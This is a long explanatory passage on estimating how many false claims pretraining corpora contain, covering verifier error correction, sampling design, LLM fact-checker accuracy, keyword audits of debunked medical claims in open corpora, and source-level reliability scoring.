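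The share of claims that can't be verified can be far larger than the share found to be false. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. They found that 68.4% of the claims were true and 30.5% had insufficient evidence, which leaves about 1.1% refuted. The false share is 1.1% if every unverifiable claim is true, and 31.6% if every one is false. Dropping the unverifiable claims would give 1.6%, but this assumes that they are false no more often than the rest. That assumption is doubtful for text that a model wrote from memory, though it may be more reasonable for a blogger's account of a holiday, which is probably true even though nobody can check it.

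More searching won't necessarily settle a claim. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not settle 29.2% of claims, although all but two of the 1,913 had at least one page of possible evidence. Combining verdicts from different sources can also obscure the result. LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation*, the project's public results page, lists 20,092 claims but 32,868 verdicts, because it adds the verdicts from Wikipedia to those from the web. The totals include 254 refutations and 15,390 unverifiable verdicts, but readers can't tell from them how many claims neither source could settle.

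### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, followed much of this procedure, although they looked for contradictions rather than falsehoods. Their system, CLAIRE, gives a language model one fact from Wikipedia. The model searches the rest of the encyclopedia for related passages, reads them and chooses what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up the difference between two people with the same name or request an explanation of a technical term. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the fact is to contradict something else in Wikipedia. In one case, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34.

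To choose a sample size, the team used a standard formula, *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*E*². The formula gives 664 facts for *z* = 2.576 (99% confidence), a margin *E* of five percentage points, and *p* = 0.5, the most cautious value. The team drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 contradicted another passage. The estimate is 23/700, or 3.3%, with a margin of 1.7 points at 99% confidence. That range corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradicted facts in the whole encyclopedia.

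The other 21 flags, nearly half, were false alarms. In separate tests, CLAIRE often confused people or things with the same name. It also counted rounding differences as disagreements, compared facts from different periods, and treated the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English version "Dreams 1" as different titles.

The 3.3% is a lower bound on contradictions because nobody checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE passed, and it probably missed some contradictions among them. On a human-labelled test set, CLAIRE achieved an AUROC of 75.1%, which means that it scores a contradicted fact higher than a consistent one about three times in four. The test set was deliberately difficult, so CLAIRE may do better on ordinary facts.

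The share of false facts in Wikipedia could be lower or higher than 3.3%, because that figure measures the share of contradicted facts. Suppose one article gives the wrong year for a treaty and ten others give the right one. All 11 facts count as contradicted, although only one is false. If all 11 articles give the same wrong year, none of the facts counts as contradicted.

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to divide among subjects.

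The team applied the same method to two datasets built from Wikipedia. AmbigQA's questions are supposed to have a single answer, but 4.0% ± 1.1 points of its examples conflicted with another passage. FEVEROUS contains claims for testing fact-checking systems, and 7.3% ± 0.5 points of the claims it labels as supported also had evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia. An auditor who checks claims against Wikipedia and stops at the first passage that agrees will therefore pass some claims that another page refutes.

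### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In a corpus audit, the verifier is the test and a false claim is the disease. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of true claims that it passes. If the true share of false claims is *p*, the verifier will flag a share *q*:

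*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

The first term covers the false claims that it catches, and the second covers the true claims that it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose the verifier catches 80% of false claims, passes 95% of true ones, and flags 8% of the sample. Then *p* = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 4%. The raw figure is twice the true rate. For 10,000 claims, the counts are:

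| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| True | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Only 320 of the 800 flagged claims, or 40%, are false. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives its general formula, *Se* × *p*/*q*.

Deleting the flagged claims therefore removes three true claims for every two false ones. The remaining text is more accurate, since only 80 of its 9,200 claims, or 0.9%, are false. But the deletion also removes 5% of the true claims, and the 80 false claims that remain are the ones the verifier rated as plausible, which may well include popular myths.

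Deleting whole documents, as quality filters do, is more drastic. If flags fell at random, 57% of documents with ten claims would contain at least one flag. Flags cluster in certain documents, so the figure would be lower, but dropping every flagged document could still remove a large part of the corpus. Deletion also becomes less efficient as the text becomes more accurate. If only 1% of claims were false, the same verifier would still flag almost 6% of all claims, and only 14% of its flags would be right.

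The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the verifier passes 93% of true claims instead of 95%, the same 8% of flags implies an error rate of 1.4%. If it passes 97%, the error rate is 6.5%. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

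A weak verifier makes this worse. The formula divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that as this number gets small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. The formula can also give a negative share of false claims if the verifier flags fewer claims than its false alarms alone should produce. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the verifier's error rates were measured on text unlike the corpus.

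People can instead check all the flagged claims and a random sample of the claims that the verifier passed. In the example, the flags contribute 8% × 40% = 3.2 points. If people find that 0.9% of the passed claims are false, these contribute another 0.8 points, and the total is again 4%. Semnani and colleagues checked only the flags in their Wikipedia study, which gave them a lower bound. If they had also checked a random sample of 300 of the 656 unflagged facts, they could have replaced that bound with an estimate.

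When an automatic checker labels claims, people need to review both its "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts, but especially the "unsupported" ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit of 300 claims from chatbot answers that had been labelled by a checker called VeriScore. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

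Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels differently. Suppose people check a random 200 claims and find 5% false, while the verifier flags 9% of those 200 and 8% of the full sample. The hand-checked claims apparently include slightly more false ones than the full sample does, so the simplest version of the method lowers the 5% estimate by one point, to 4%. The method requires the hand-checked claims to be representative of the corpus. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it still works when the hand-checked set has a different mix of true and false claims, as long as the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

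### Why ten claims from one page count for less than ten

Claims from the same document tend to be true or false together. A page that promotes a miracle cure may contain eight false claims, while a page of train times may contain none. A second claim from the same page therefore adds less information than a claim from a different page.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. When every document contributes the same number of claims, PlasmoGenEpi's tutorial *The Design Effect* gives the formula 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *n* is that number and *r* is the correlation between verdicts in the same document.

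Suppose the auditor checks 2,000 claims, ten from each of 200 documents, and the correlation between claims in the same document is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the sample is about as precise as 2,000/3.7 ≈ 540 independent claims. If 8% are flagged, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/540) ≈ 1.17 points, and the 95% margin is 2.3 points. Correcting for verifier error divides the margin by 0.75, which widens it to about 3 points. The estimated error rate is then about 4% ± 3 points, if the auditor treats the verifier's error rates as known. Ignoring the clustering would give a margin of only ± 1.6 points.

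Taking two claims from each of 1,000 documents would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points with the same number of verdicts. This is usually worthwhile, since drawing another document takes little work compared with checking a claim. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and Kalton and colleagues warn against using one survey's design effect for another. An auditor could estimate the correlation from a pilot of perhaps 50 documents.

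In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the verifier's error rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the auditor uses 100 false and 100 true claims labelled by humans, the margin in the example grows from 3 points to about 6. With 20 false and 180 true claims, it grows to about 5, because most claims in the corpus are true, so the specificity matters more. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set before deciding how to divide the rest between true and false claims.

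With margins this wide, the automatic verifier adds little to a small audit. If people judged all 2,000 claims without error, and false claims clustered as strongly as the flags, the margin would be about 1.7 points. Checking the 160 flags and 300 of the passed claims by hand would give a margin of about 1.9 points with less than a quarter of the human work. The Rogan-Gladen formula is more useful when someone has already measured the verifier's error rates well on similar text, or when the auditor wants to judge hundreds of thousands of claims automatically.

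*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines both corrections on real data. An AI judge with a measured sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8% decided whether pairs of points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. To get an interval, the researchers used the cluster bootstrap. They drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the share of similar pairs. They then varied the sensitivity and specificity at random to reflect the size of the labelled set, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A corpus auditor could do the same with documents in place of papers.

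### How accurate automatic verifiers are

Recent tests of verifiers mostly report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives each verdict equal weight, however rare it is. To score high, a verifier must find most of the claims that deserve each verdict and rarely give that verdict to other claims.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It took 15,992 claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X, and tested ten models on the most recent ones. xAI's Grok-4.3 with web search did best, scoring 83.8. The lowest score with search was 75.6, and no model scored above 71.6 without it. Telling a model to reason for longer was a poor substitute for search, since it helped two of the five models that had the option and hurt the other three.

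Results with web search varied considerably by language and topic:

| Language | Grok-4.3, politics | Grok-4.3, finance | GPT-5-nano, politics | GPT-5-nano, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.1 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 74.0 |
| Spanish | 80.2 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| French | 82.5 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 59.5 |
| Japanese | 88.5 | 92.5 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Portuguese | 83.0 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 |

Both models did best on Japanese finance and worst on French finance, so verifiers are not always most accurate in English. The French finance figures come from only 106 claims and could easily be off by several points. The labels came from the notes and matched the researchers' own verdicts on 90.3% of the examples the researchers checked, so some of the models' apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. But a model with web search might find an existing fact-check of the same post, which would inflate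 its score.

Finding the right evidence is often harder than judging it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 real-world claims under three conditions. The model judged 81.0% of the claims correctly with no evidence, 87.3% with evidence selected by people, and only 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching search. With so few claims, the difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but the drop to 38.1% could not. An auditor with a weak search system might get more accurate results by giving the verifier no evidence.

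Niwa and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in Japanese. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 scored 55 and 60 from memory, 77 and 75 with the deciding passage, and about 70 when they had to find it among up to ten pages. Four smaller open models seemed to treat the text surrounding a claim as evidence for it. When the researchers also gave them the full answer that a claim came from, one model's share of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%. An auditor who uses a small model should therefore write the necessary context into the claim and withhold the rest of the document.

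Misleading evidence does even more damage. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, altered the evidence for 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Misleading edits reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 80% to 17% in English, and the losses were larger in languages with less text online. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much of the gap between languages.

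Older models without search had larger gaps. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of claims in Serbian and 12.5% in Dutch. By topic, it was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% of claims about health. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between languages and topics persist in newer models.

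Models are also less reliable at checking complex claims. When Seo and colleagues gave models the relevant document, the best model of early 2025 scored 93.2 on scientific claims but 75.1 on a set of claims that required several steps of reasoning, such as combining figures from a table.

If the verifier's accuracy varies between languages or subjects, an audit can show differences that don't exist. Suppose 4% of both English and French claims are false and the verifier catches 80% of them, but it passes 95% of true claims in English and only 90% in French. It will flag 12.8% of the French claims. If the auditor corrects this figure with the English error rates, the estimated share of false French claims will be 10.4%, and French text will look more than twice as inaccurate as English text. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates wherever they differ between groups, so an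 auditor needs human-labelled claims in every major language and subject.

None of these benchmarks draws its claims at random from a pretraining corpus. They mostly use disputed statements, which are probably harder to judge than simple facts like the boiling point of ethanol, so a verifier may do better on ordinary web text. But the benchmarks also contain a much higher share of false claims than ordinary web text does, 38% in Singh and colleagues' data. If only 4% of the claims in a corpus were false, and a verifier judged 84% of both true and false claims correctly, it would flag 19% of all claims as false, and fewer than one in five of those flags would be correct.

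### The cost of a sample and of checking everything

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators. At that price, human verdicts on 2,000 claims would cost $15,000, and the mixed design with 460 human checks would cost about $3,500 plus the price of running the verifier. The margin of error depends on the number of claims and documents in the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so the same sample works about as well for 15 billion tokens as for 15 trillion.

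Checking every claim in a corpus would take far more money and labor than checking a sample. If FineWeb has one checkable claim per 30 tokens, its 15 trillion tokens contain 500 billion claims. Having people check them all would cost $3.75 trillion at Niwa and colleagues' rate. Semnani and colleagues' annotators took 6.5 minutes per fact, and at that speed the work would occupy 27 million people for a year.

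Checking claims by machine is much cheaper but still expensive. Singh and colleagues note that web search for models can cost tens of dollars per 1,000 sources. At $10 per 1,000 sources and one source per claim, the searches alone would cost $5 billion. The total could be higher, since Grok-4.3 cited about 22 web addresses per claim. An auditor could save money by checking duplicated text only once, or by searching a stored collection of documents instead of the live web.

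One claim per 30 tokens may also be too low an estimate. Semnani and colleagues split 10,000 short Wikipedia passages into 89,300 facts, about nine per passage. The longest passages had 320 characters, or around 80 tokens, so there was on average at least one fact for every nine tokens. Most web text contains fewer facts per token than an encyclopedia, but an audit that split sentences this finely could still produce well over a trillion claims.

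Even if money were no limit, a complete check would still be subject to the verifier's errors. At the error rates in the worked example, it would correctly flag 16 billion false claims, miss 4 billion, and wrongly flag 24 billion true ones. Checking a sample of 2,000 claims avoids most of the cost and can estimate the share of false claims in the corpus, but it would contain only about 80 false claims, so removing them would do little to clean the corpus. A developer who wants to know where a particular falsehood appears has to search for it directly.

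## Tracing particular disputed claims from corpus to model

A targeted audit estimates how often a particular falsehood appears in a corpus. It has five steps:

1. Choose claims that are known to be false.
2. Search an index of the corpus for documents that contain each claim's key terms.
3. Draw a random sample of the matches.
4. Classify each sampled document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear.
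5. Scale the sample up to the whole corpus.

The audit gives each claim a support ratio, which is the share of documents that endorse the claim among those that take a side. It can't give a claim error rate, because the auditor picked the claims for being false. Researchers can then ask a model trained on the same corpus about the same claims and see whether its answers follow the support ratios.

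### Searching trillions of words

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents WIMBD, a set of tools for counting and searching the text of large corpora. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find pages about vaccines and autism, it keeps the documents that appear on the lists for both words.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a different index, a suffix array, which suits searches for exact phrases. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "vaccines cause autism" are therefore adjacent in the list, and the software can count them by finding the first and last. Counting a phrase in RedPajama, an open corpus of more than a trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 21 terabytes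 for Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens (*Dolma*, 2024).

Neither tool can distinguish a myth from its rebuttal. "There is no evidence that vaccines cause autism" contains the phrase "vaccines cause autism", so a person or a model still has to read the matches. Duplicates can also inflate the number of matches. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, so 100 matches may contain far fewer than 100 different texts.

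### Twelve medical claims in three corpora

In the main study of this kind, *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) compiled 12 pairs of keywords that stand for disputed or debunked medical claims and used WIMBD to search for them in Dolma, C4 and RedPajama.

For each pair, they first counted the documents that contain both keywords, *N*<sub>total</sub>. Many long pages mention both terms without connecting them, so the researchers kept only documents in which the keywords appear within 200 characters of each other, up to a maximum of 100. The share of scanned documents that passed this test is ρ. GPT-4o then labelled each remaining document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown, which gave the counts *s*, *o* and *u*. The two results are:

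support ratio = *s* / (*s* + *o*)

estimated supporting documents = *s* / (*s* + *o* + *u*) × ρ × *N*<sub>total</sub>

Suppose 500,000 documents contain both keywords, and the researchers scan 400 of them to find 100 with the keywords close together, so ρ is 0.25. If 20 of the 100 support the claim, 45 oppose it and 35 are unclear, the support ratio is 20/65, or 31%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 0.2 × 0.25 × 500,000 = 25,000. Unclear documents lower this estimate but don't affect the ratio.

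The table gives the support ratio for each pair, with the estimated number of supporting documents in brackets.

| Keyword pair | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
| Gerson (a diet-based therapy), cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) | 57% (1,800) |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 43% (1,800) | 54% (30) | 47% (470) |
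| Vaccines, autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% (27,000) | – | 35% (7,700) |
| Masks, oxygenation | 29% (390) | 0% (0) | 33% (52) |
| Chelation therapy (removing metals from the body), autism | 23% (990) | 44% (45) | 24% (550) |
| Chelation therapy, cancer | 20% (780) | 19% (24) | 0% (0) |
| 5G, COVID | 13% (7,000) | – | 4% (1,100) |
| MMS (a bleach sold as a cure), autism | 6% (120) | 58% (8) | 5% (66) |
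| Vaccines, microchips | 4% (330) | 4% (1) | 10% (390) |

The claims rank very differently by count than by ratio. The claimed link between vaccines and autism has by far the most supporting documents in Dolma, but its ratio of 31% implies about 102,000 opposing ones. Magnet therapy has only 330 supporting documents, but they outnumber the opposing ones two to one because few people have written to debunk it.

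C4 has no COVID figures because its pages date from April 2019 or earlier. Most of its matches for masks and oxygen were about other things, such as spa treatments. Several other C4 ratios are also fragile because the estimated number of supporting documents is very small.

The researchers also examined a true claim, that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side opposed it, and many of these included personal anecdotes.

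### What the models answered

Jia and colleagues asked four general instruction-tuned models (Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct) two kinds of question. Direct questions were about whether there is any evidence for a claim. Presuppositional questions, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", took the claim for granted.

| | Denied the claim | Neutral | Endorsed the claim |
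|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presuppositional question | 54% | 13% | 31% |

All four models correctly answered the direct question about chelation and cancer. When the question presupposed the benefit, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use chelation for cancer, while the answers from Alpaca and Llama 3.1 implied that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training endorsed the claim in 17% of answers to direct questions, which was no better than models without it, and in 27% of answers to questions that presupposed the benefit, which was only slightly better.

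The wording therefore made a large difference even though the corpus was the same. This may be because people who write about *how* chelation cures cancer mostly believe that it does, so texts that resemble the question have a higher support ratio than the corpus as a whole. Nobody has measured this, but an auditor could do so by searching for the question's phrasing instead of its keywords.

Outsiders can search the training corpora of three of the models: OLMo (Dolma), Flan-T5 (C4) and Alpaca (RedPajama). None of these models denied that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer or that magnet therapy works for arthritis. Those two claims had the highest support ratios in Dolma and C4. In RedPajama, the Gerson claim had a slightly higher ratio than either.

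To compare the support ratio with the number of supporting documents, the researchers gave each denial 0 points, each neutral answer 1 and each endorsement 2, and added up the points for the two questions. When they split the claims into halves by support ratio, Alpaca averaged 0.5 points on the low half and 1.5 on the high half. When they split the claims by document count instead, Alpaca scored higher on the low half, averaging 1.33 points against 0.67 on the high half. OLMo averaged 0.33 on the low half and 0.67 on the high half by ratio, and 0.5 on both halves by count.

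The arithmetic of pretraining would lead us to expect this. In the knuckle-cracking example, 70 of 100 passages had the false ending. If 700 of 10,000 had it, the model would have learned to give that ending a probability of 0.07 instead of 0.7, despite seeing ten times as many false passages. Jia and colleagues similarly conclude that a false claim doesn't have to be frequent to spread to a model if too few documents debunk it.

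### How far the evidence goes

The theory is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. A claim's points had a correlation of 0.28 with its support ratio and −0.20 with the count. With 12 claims, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level. OLMo's rise from 0.33 to 0.67 is a gain of two points across six claims, which could come from a single answer changing from denial to endorsement. If the true correlation is 0.28, researchers would need about 100 claims for an 80% chance of detecting it.

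The measurements are also rough. If all 100 sampled documents had taken a side, the 31% for vaccines and autism would have a sampling margin of error of about nine points. Many documents were unclear, so the actual margin is wider. The paper reports no human check of GPT-4o's labels for these documents. If GPT-4o mislabelled one in ten supporting documents and one in ten opposing ones, a measured ratio of 31% would correspond to a true ratio of 26%. One researcher classified all the models' answers. The reported percentages fit a total of 48 answers per question type, one for each model and claim, so the endorsements rose from five to 15. A model may also answer differently if asked the same question again.

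A myth's fame could produce the same pattern even if the support ratio in the corpus had no effect. Famous myths attract a lot of debunking, which lowers their support ratio. Developers also know about these myths and may train their models to reject them after pretraining. Plausibility may also matter, since claims about fluoride and magnets may sound more plausible than claims about microchips in vaccines.

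Another part of the same study shows how hard it is to attribute a model's accuracy to a particular corpus. Jia and colleagues tested whether models could work out what 59 medical abbreviations stood for in clinical notes. The abbreviations had 147 meanings in total. "BM", for example, can mean bone marrow or breast milk. Accuracy rose with the number of documents that linked an abbreviation to the right meaning, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. These results are much firmer than those for false claims. But LLaMA 7B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with counts from RedPajama, a public imitation of its training data, and 0.64 with counts from Dolma. The corpora draw on much the same web, so counts from one predict accuracy almost as well as counts from another. Because RedPajama is only an imitation, its link to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA, is looser still.

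All the models are old by now. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and the others are about as old or older. None of the four general models had more than 11 billion parameters. Current models probably deny most of these claims when asked directly, but it is less clear whether they still answer as if a claim were true when the question presupposes it.

### Where the supporting documents came from

Jia and colleagues also sorted the supporting documents in Dolma by type of source. They gave GPT-4o each document's web address and first 5,000 characters and had it assign the document to one of nine categories. Most of the support came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very little from research papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. The researchers suggest that developers could use this classification to filter their corpora further.

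The results don't show that filtering by source would work, though it would be reasonable to try. The researchers classified the sources of only the supporting documents, and newspapers presumably publish many of the rebuttals. Suppose news articles make up 20% of the documents that support a link between vaccines and autism and 40% of those that oppose it. Dropping all news from Dolma would leave about 37,000 supporting and 61,000 opposing documents. The number of supporting documents would fall by a fifth, but the support ratio would rise from 31% to 38%. If the ratio matters more than the count, the filter would make the model worse on this claim.

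Filtering by source would also remove useful text. Personal blogs supplied 36% of the sampled documents that used "trach" for tracheotomy, and commercial health sites supplied 54% of those that used "ES" for extra strength. Before dropping a category, a developer could calculate how the ratio of supporting to opposing documents would change for a few dozen claims.

### From an answer back to the text

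*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces an OLMo model's answer back to its training data, the opposite direction from a targeted audit, which starts with a claim and ends with a model's answer. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data, which comes to 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model covered. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

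In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and a user could open a matching document and look up its original web address. An auditor could trace a myth the same way. But Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have produced the same sentence without that document, and the document might go on to refute the claim.

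Word-for-word matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name broke the match. Reworded prose would probably cause similar trouble when tracing health myths, which people retell in many different words.

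### Larger studies of political text

The medical study does not appear to have been replicated. WIMBD's RedPajama index became inaccessible while Jia and colleagues were still working, so anyone repeating that part of the study might have to build a new one. The closest later work uses nearly the same method to study political opinions, where the models' answers can't be marked true or false.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used WIMBD to find documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, and its ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings on a sample of 80. The views of two OLMo models correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, their training corpus, but had no significant correlation with those of surveyed Americans. However, GPT-4o's views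 also matched Dolma's, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents at random instead of searching for keywords. Their stance score, (*s* − *o*)/(*s* + *o*), equals twice the support ratio minus one. They calculated it for eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and collected 2,160 answers per statement from each model, varying the wording and the instructions. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. For the OLMo 3 model, it was already 0.92 before any post-training, which makes it less likely that post-training alone explains the match.

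These correlations are much stronger than the 0.28 for medical claims, though each comes from only eight issues. The stances in the different pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so it is again hard to attribute a model's stances to any one corpus. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative and don't claim that changing the data would change the models proportionally.

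To test for a cause, researchers have to change the training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined such a test with a corpus search. The researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and found long shared word sequences in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the matches.

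The team then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but by less, so the effect came partly from the scripted content and not just from training on more Chinese text.

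This is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, but it concerns favourability rather than factual accuracy. The conditions also made a strong effect more likely. Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese, and it was trained on the scripted articles all together at the end of pretraining. Documents repeating a health myth from the web are usually scattered through a model's training data, mixed with rebuttals.

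## Scoring sources and documents instead of claims

A targeted search covers only the falsehoods an auditor already knows about, and checking every claim in a corpus as large as FineWeb could cost billions of dollars. Developers still have to decide which documents to keep, so they score whole sources or documents instead of claims. A source score estimates how reliable a page or website is and applies to everything on it. A quality filter judges each document by its text and keeps or drops the whole document. Both methods cost little. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI describes labelling 23.6 billion web documents in about a week with 512 graphics chips.

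The drawback is that true and false claims in the same source or document get the same score. Suppose 90% of the claims in a corpus come from sites where 2% are false, and 10% come from sites where 20% are false. Overall, 3.8% of the claims are false. Dropping the less accurate sites lowers that to 2% and removes just over half of the false claims, but four out of five of the claims it removes are true. Even a reliable site can carry text by strangers, since many websites publish readers' comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

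An auditor can use a rough score more safely than a developer can. If the auditor uses it only to stratify a sample, an inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A developer who deletes documents based on an inaccurate score loses whatever was true in them.

### Human ratings of websites

The simplest source score is a person's judgement of the site. In 2018 Baly and colleagues collected ratings from a website that reviews news outlets for factual reliability and political leaning. A reviewer can notice things software tends to miss, such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes. But reviewers can cover only a small part of the web, and they concentrate on news, whereas much of the support for health myths in Dolma came from commercial health sites and personal blogs.

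Such ratings are also open to political dispute. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, point out that readers are more likely to trust news as factual if its politics match their own. Reviewers may have the same tendency, so a developer who uses their ratings should at least check whether most of the low-rated outlets share a political leaning.

### How Knowledge-Based Trust works

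Researchers at Google tried to score websites automatically by the facts on them. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, define a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. A page that gives few facts loses nothing if they are right. This is much closer to a claim error rate than most quality scores are, but it involves a circle: a site is accurate if its facts are true, and a fact is probably true if accurate sites state it. The method starts with a guess and improves it in rounds:

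1. Extract facts. Sixteen programs read web pages and pull out statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Estimate whether the page really states each fact. Every extraction program has a recall *R*, the chance that it finds a fact that is on the page, and a false-alarm rate *Q*, the chance that it reports one that isn't. A program that reports the fact adds log(*R*/*Q*) to the evidence, and a program that doesn't report it adds log((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)), which is negative for any useful program. The method converts the total into a probability.
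3. Estimate which value is true. Each source that states a value gives it a vote of ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)), where *A* is the source's accuracy and *n* is the number of possible wrong values. The method assumes that exactly one value is true. A value's probability is *e* to the power of its total vote, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all possible values.
4. Update each source's accuracy. The new figure is the average probability of the facts that the source states. Facts that the page may not really state count for less.
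5. Update *R* and *Q* for each program, and repeat from the second step.

After the last round, each source's accuracy is its Knowledge-Based Trust score. Most pages yield too few facts for a stable score, so the software merges sources with fewer than five facts into larger ones, such as a whole website. It also splits very large sources to save computing time.

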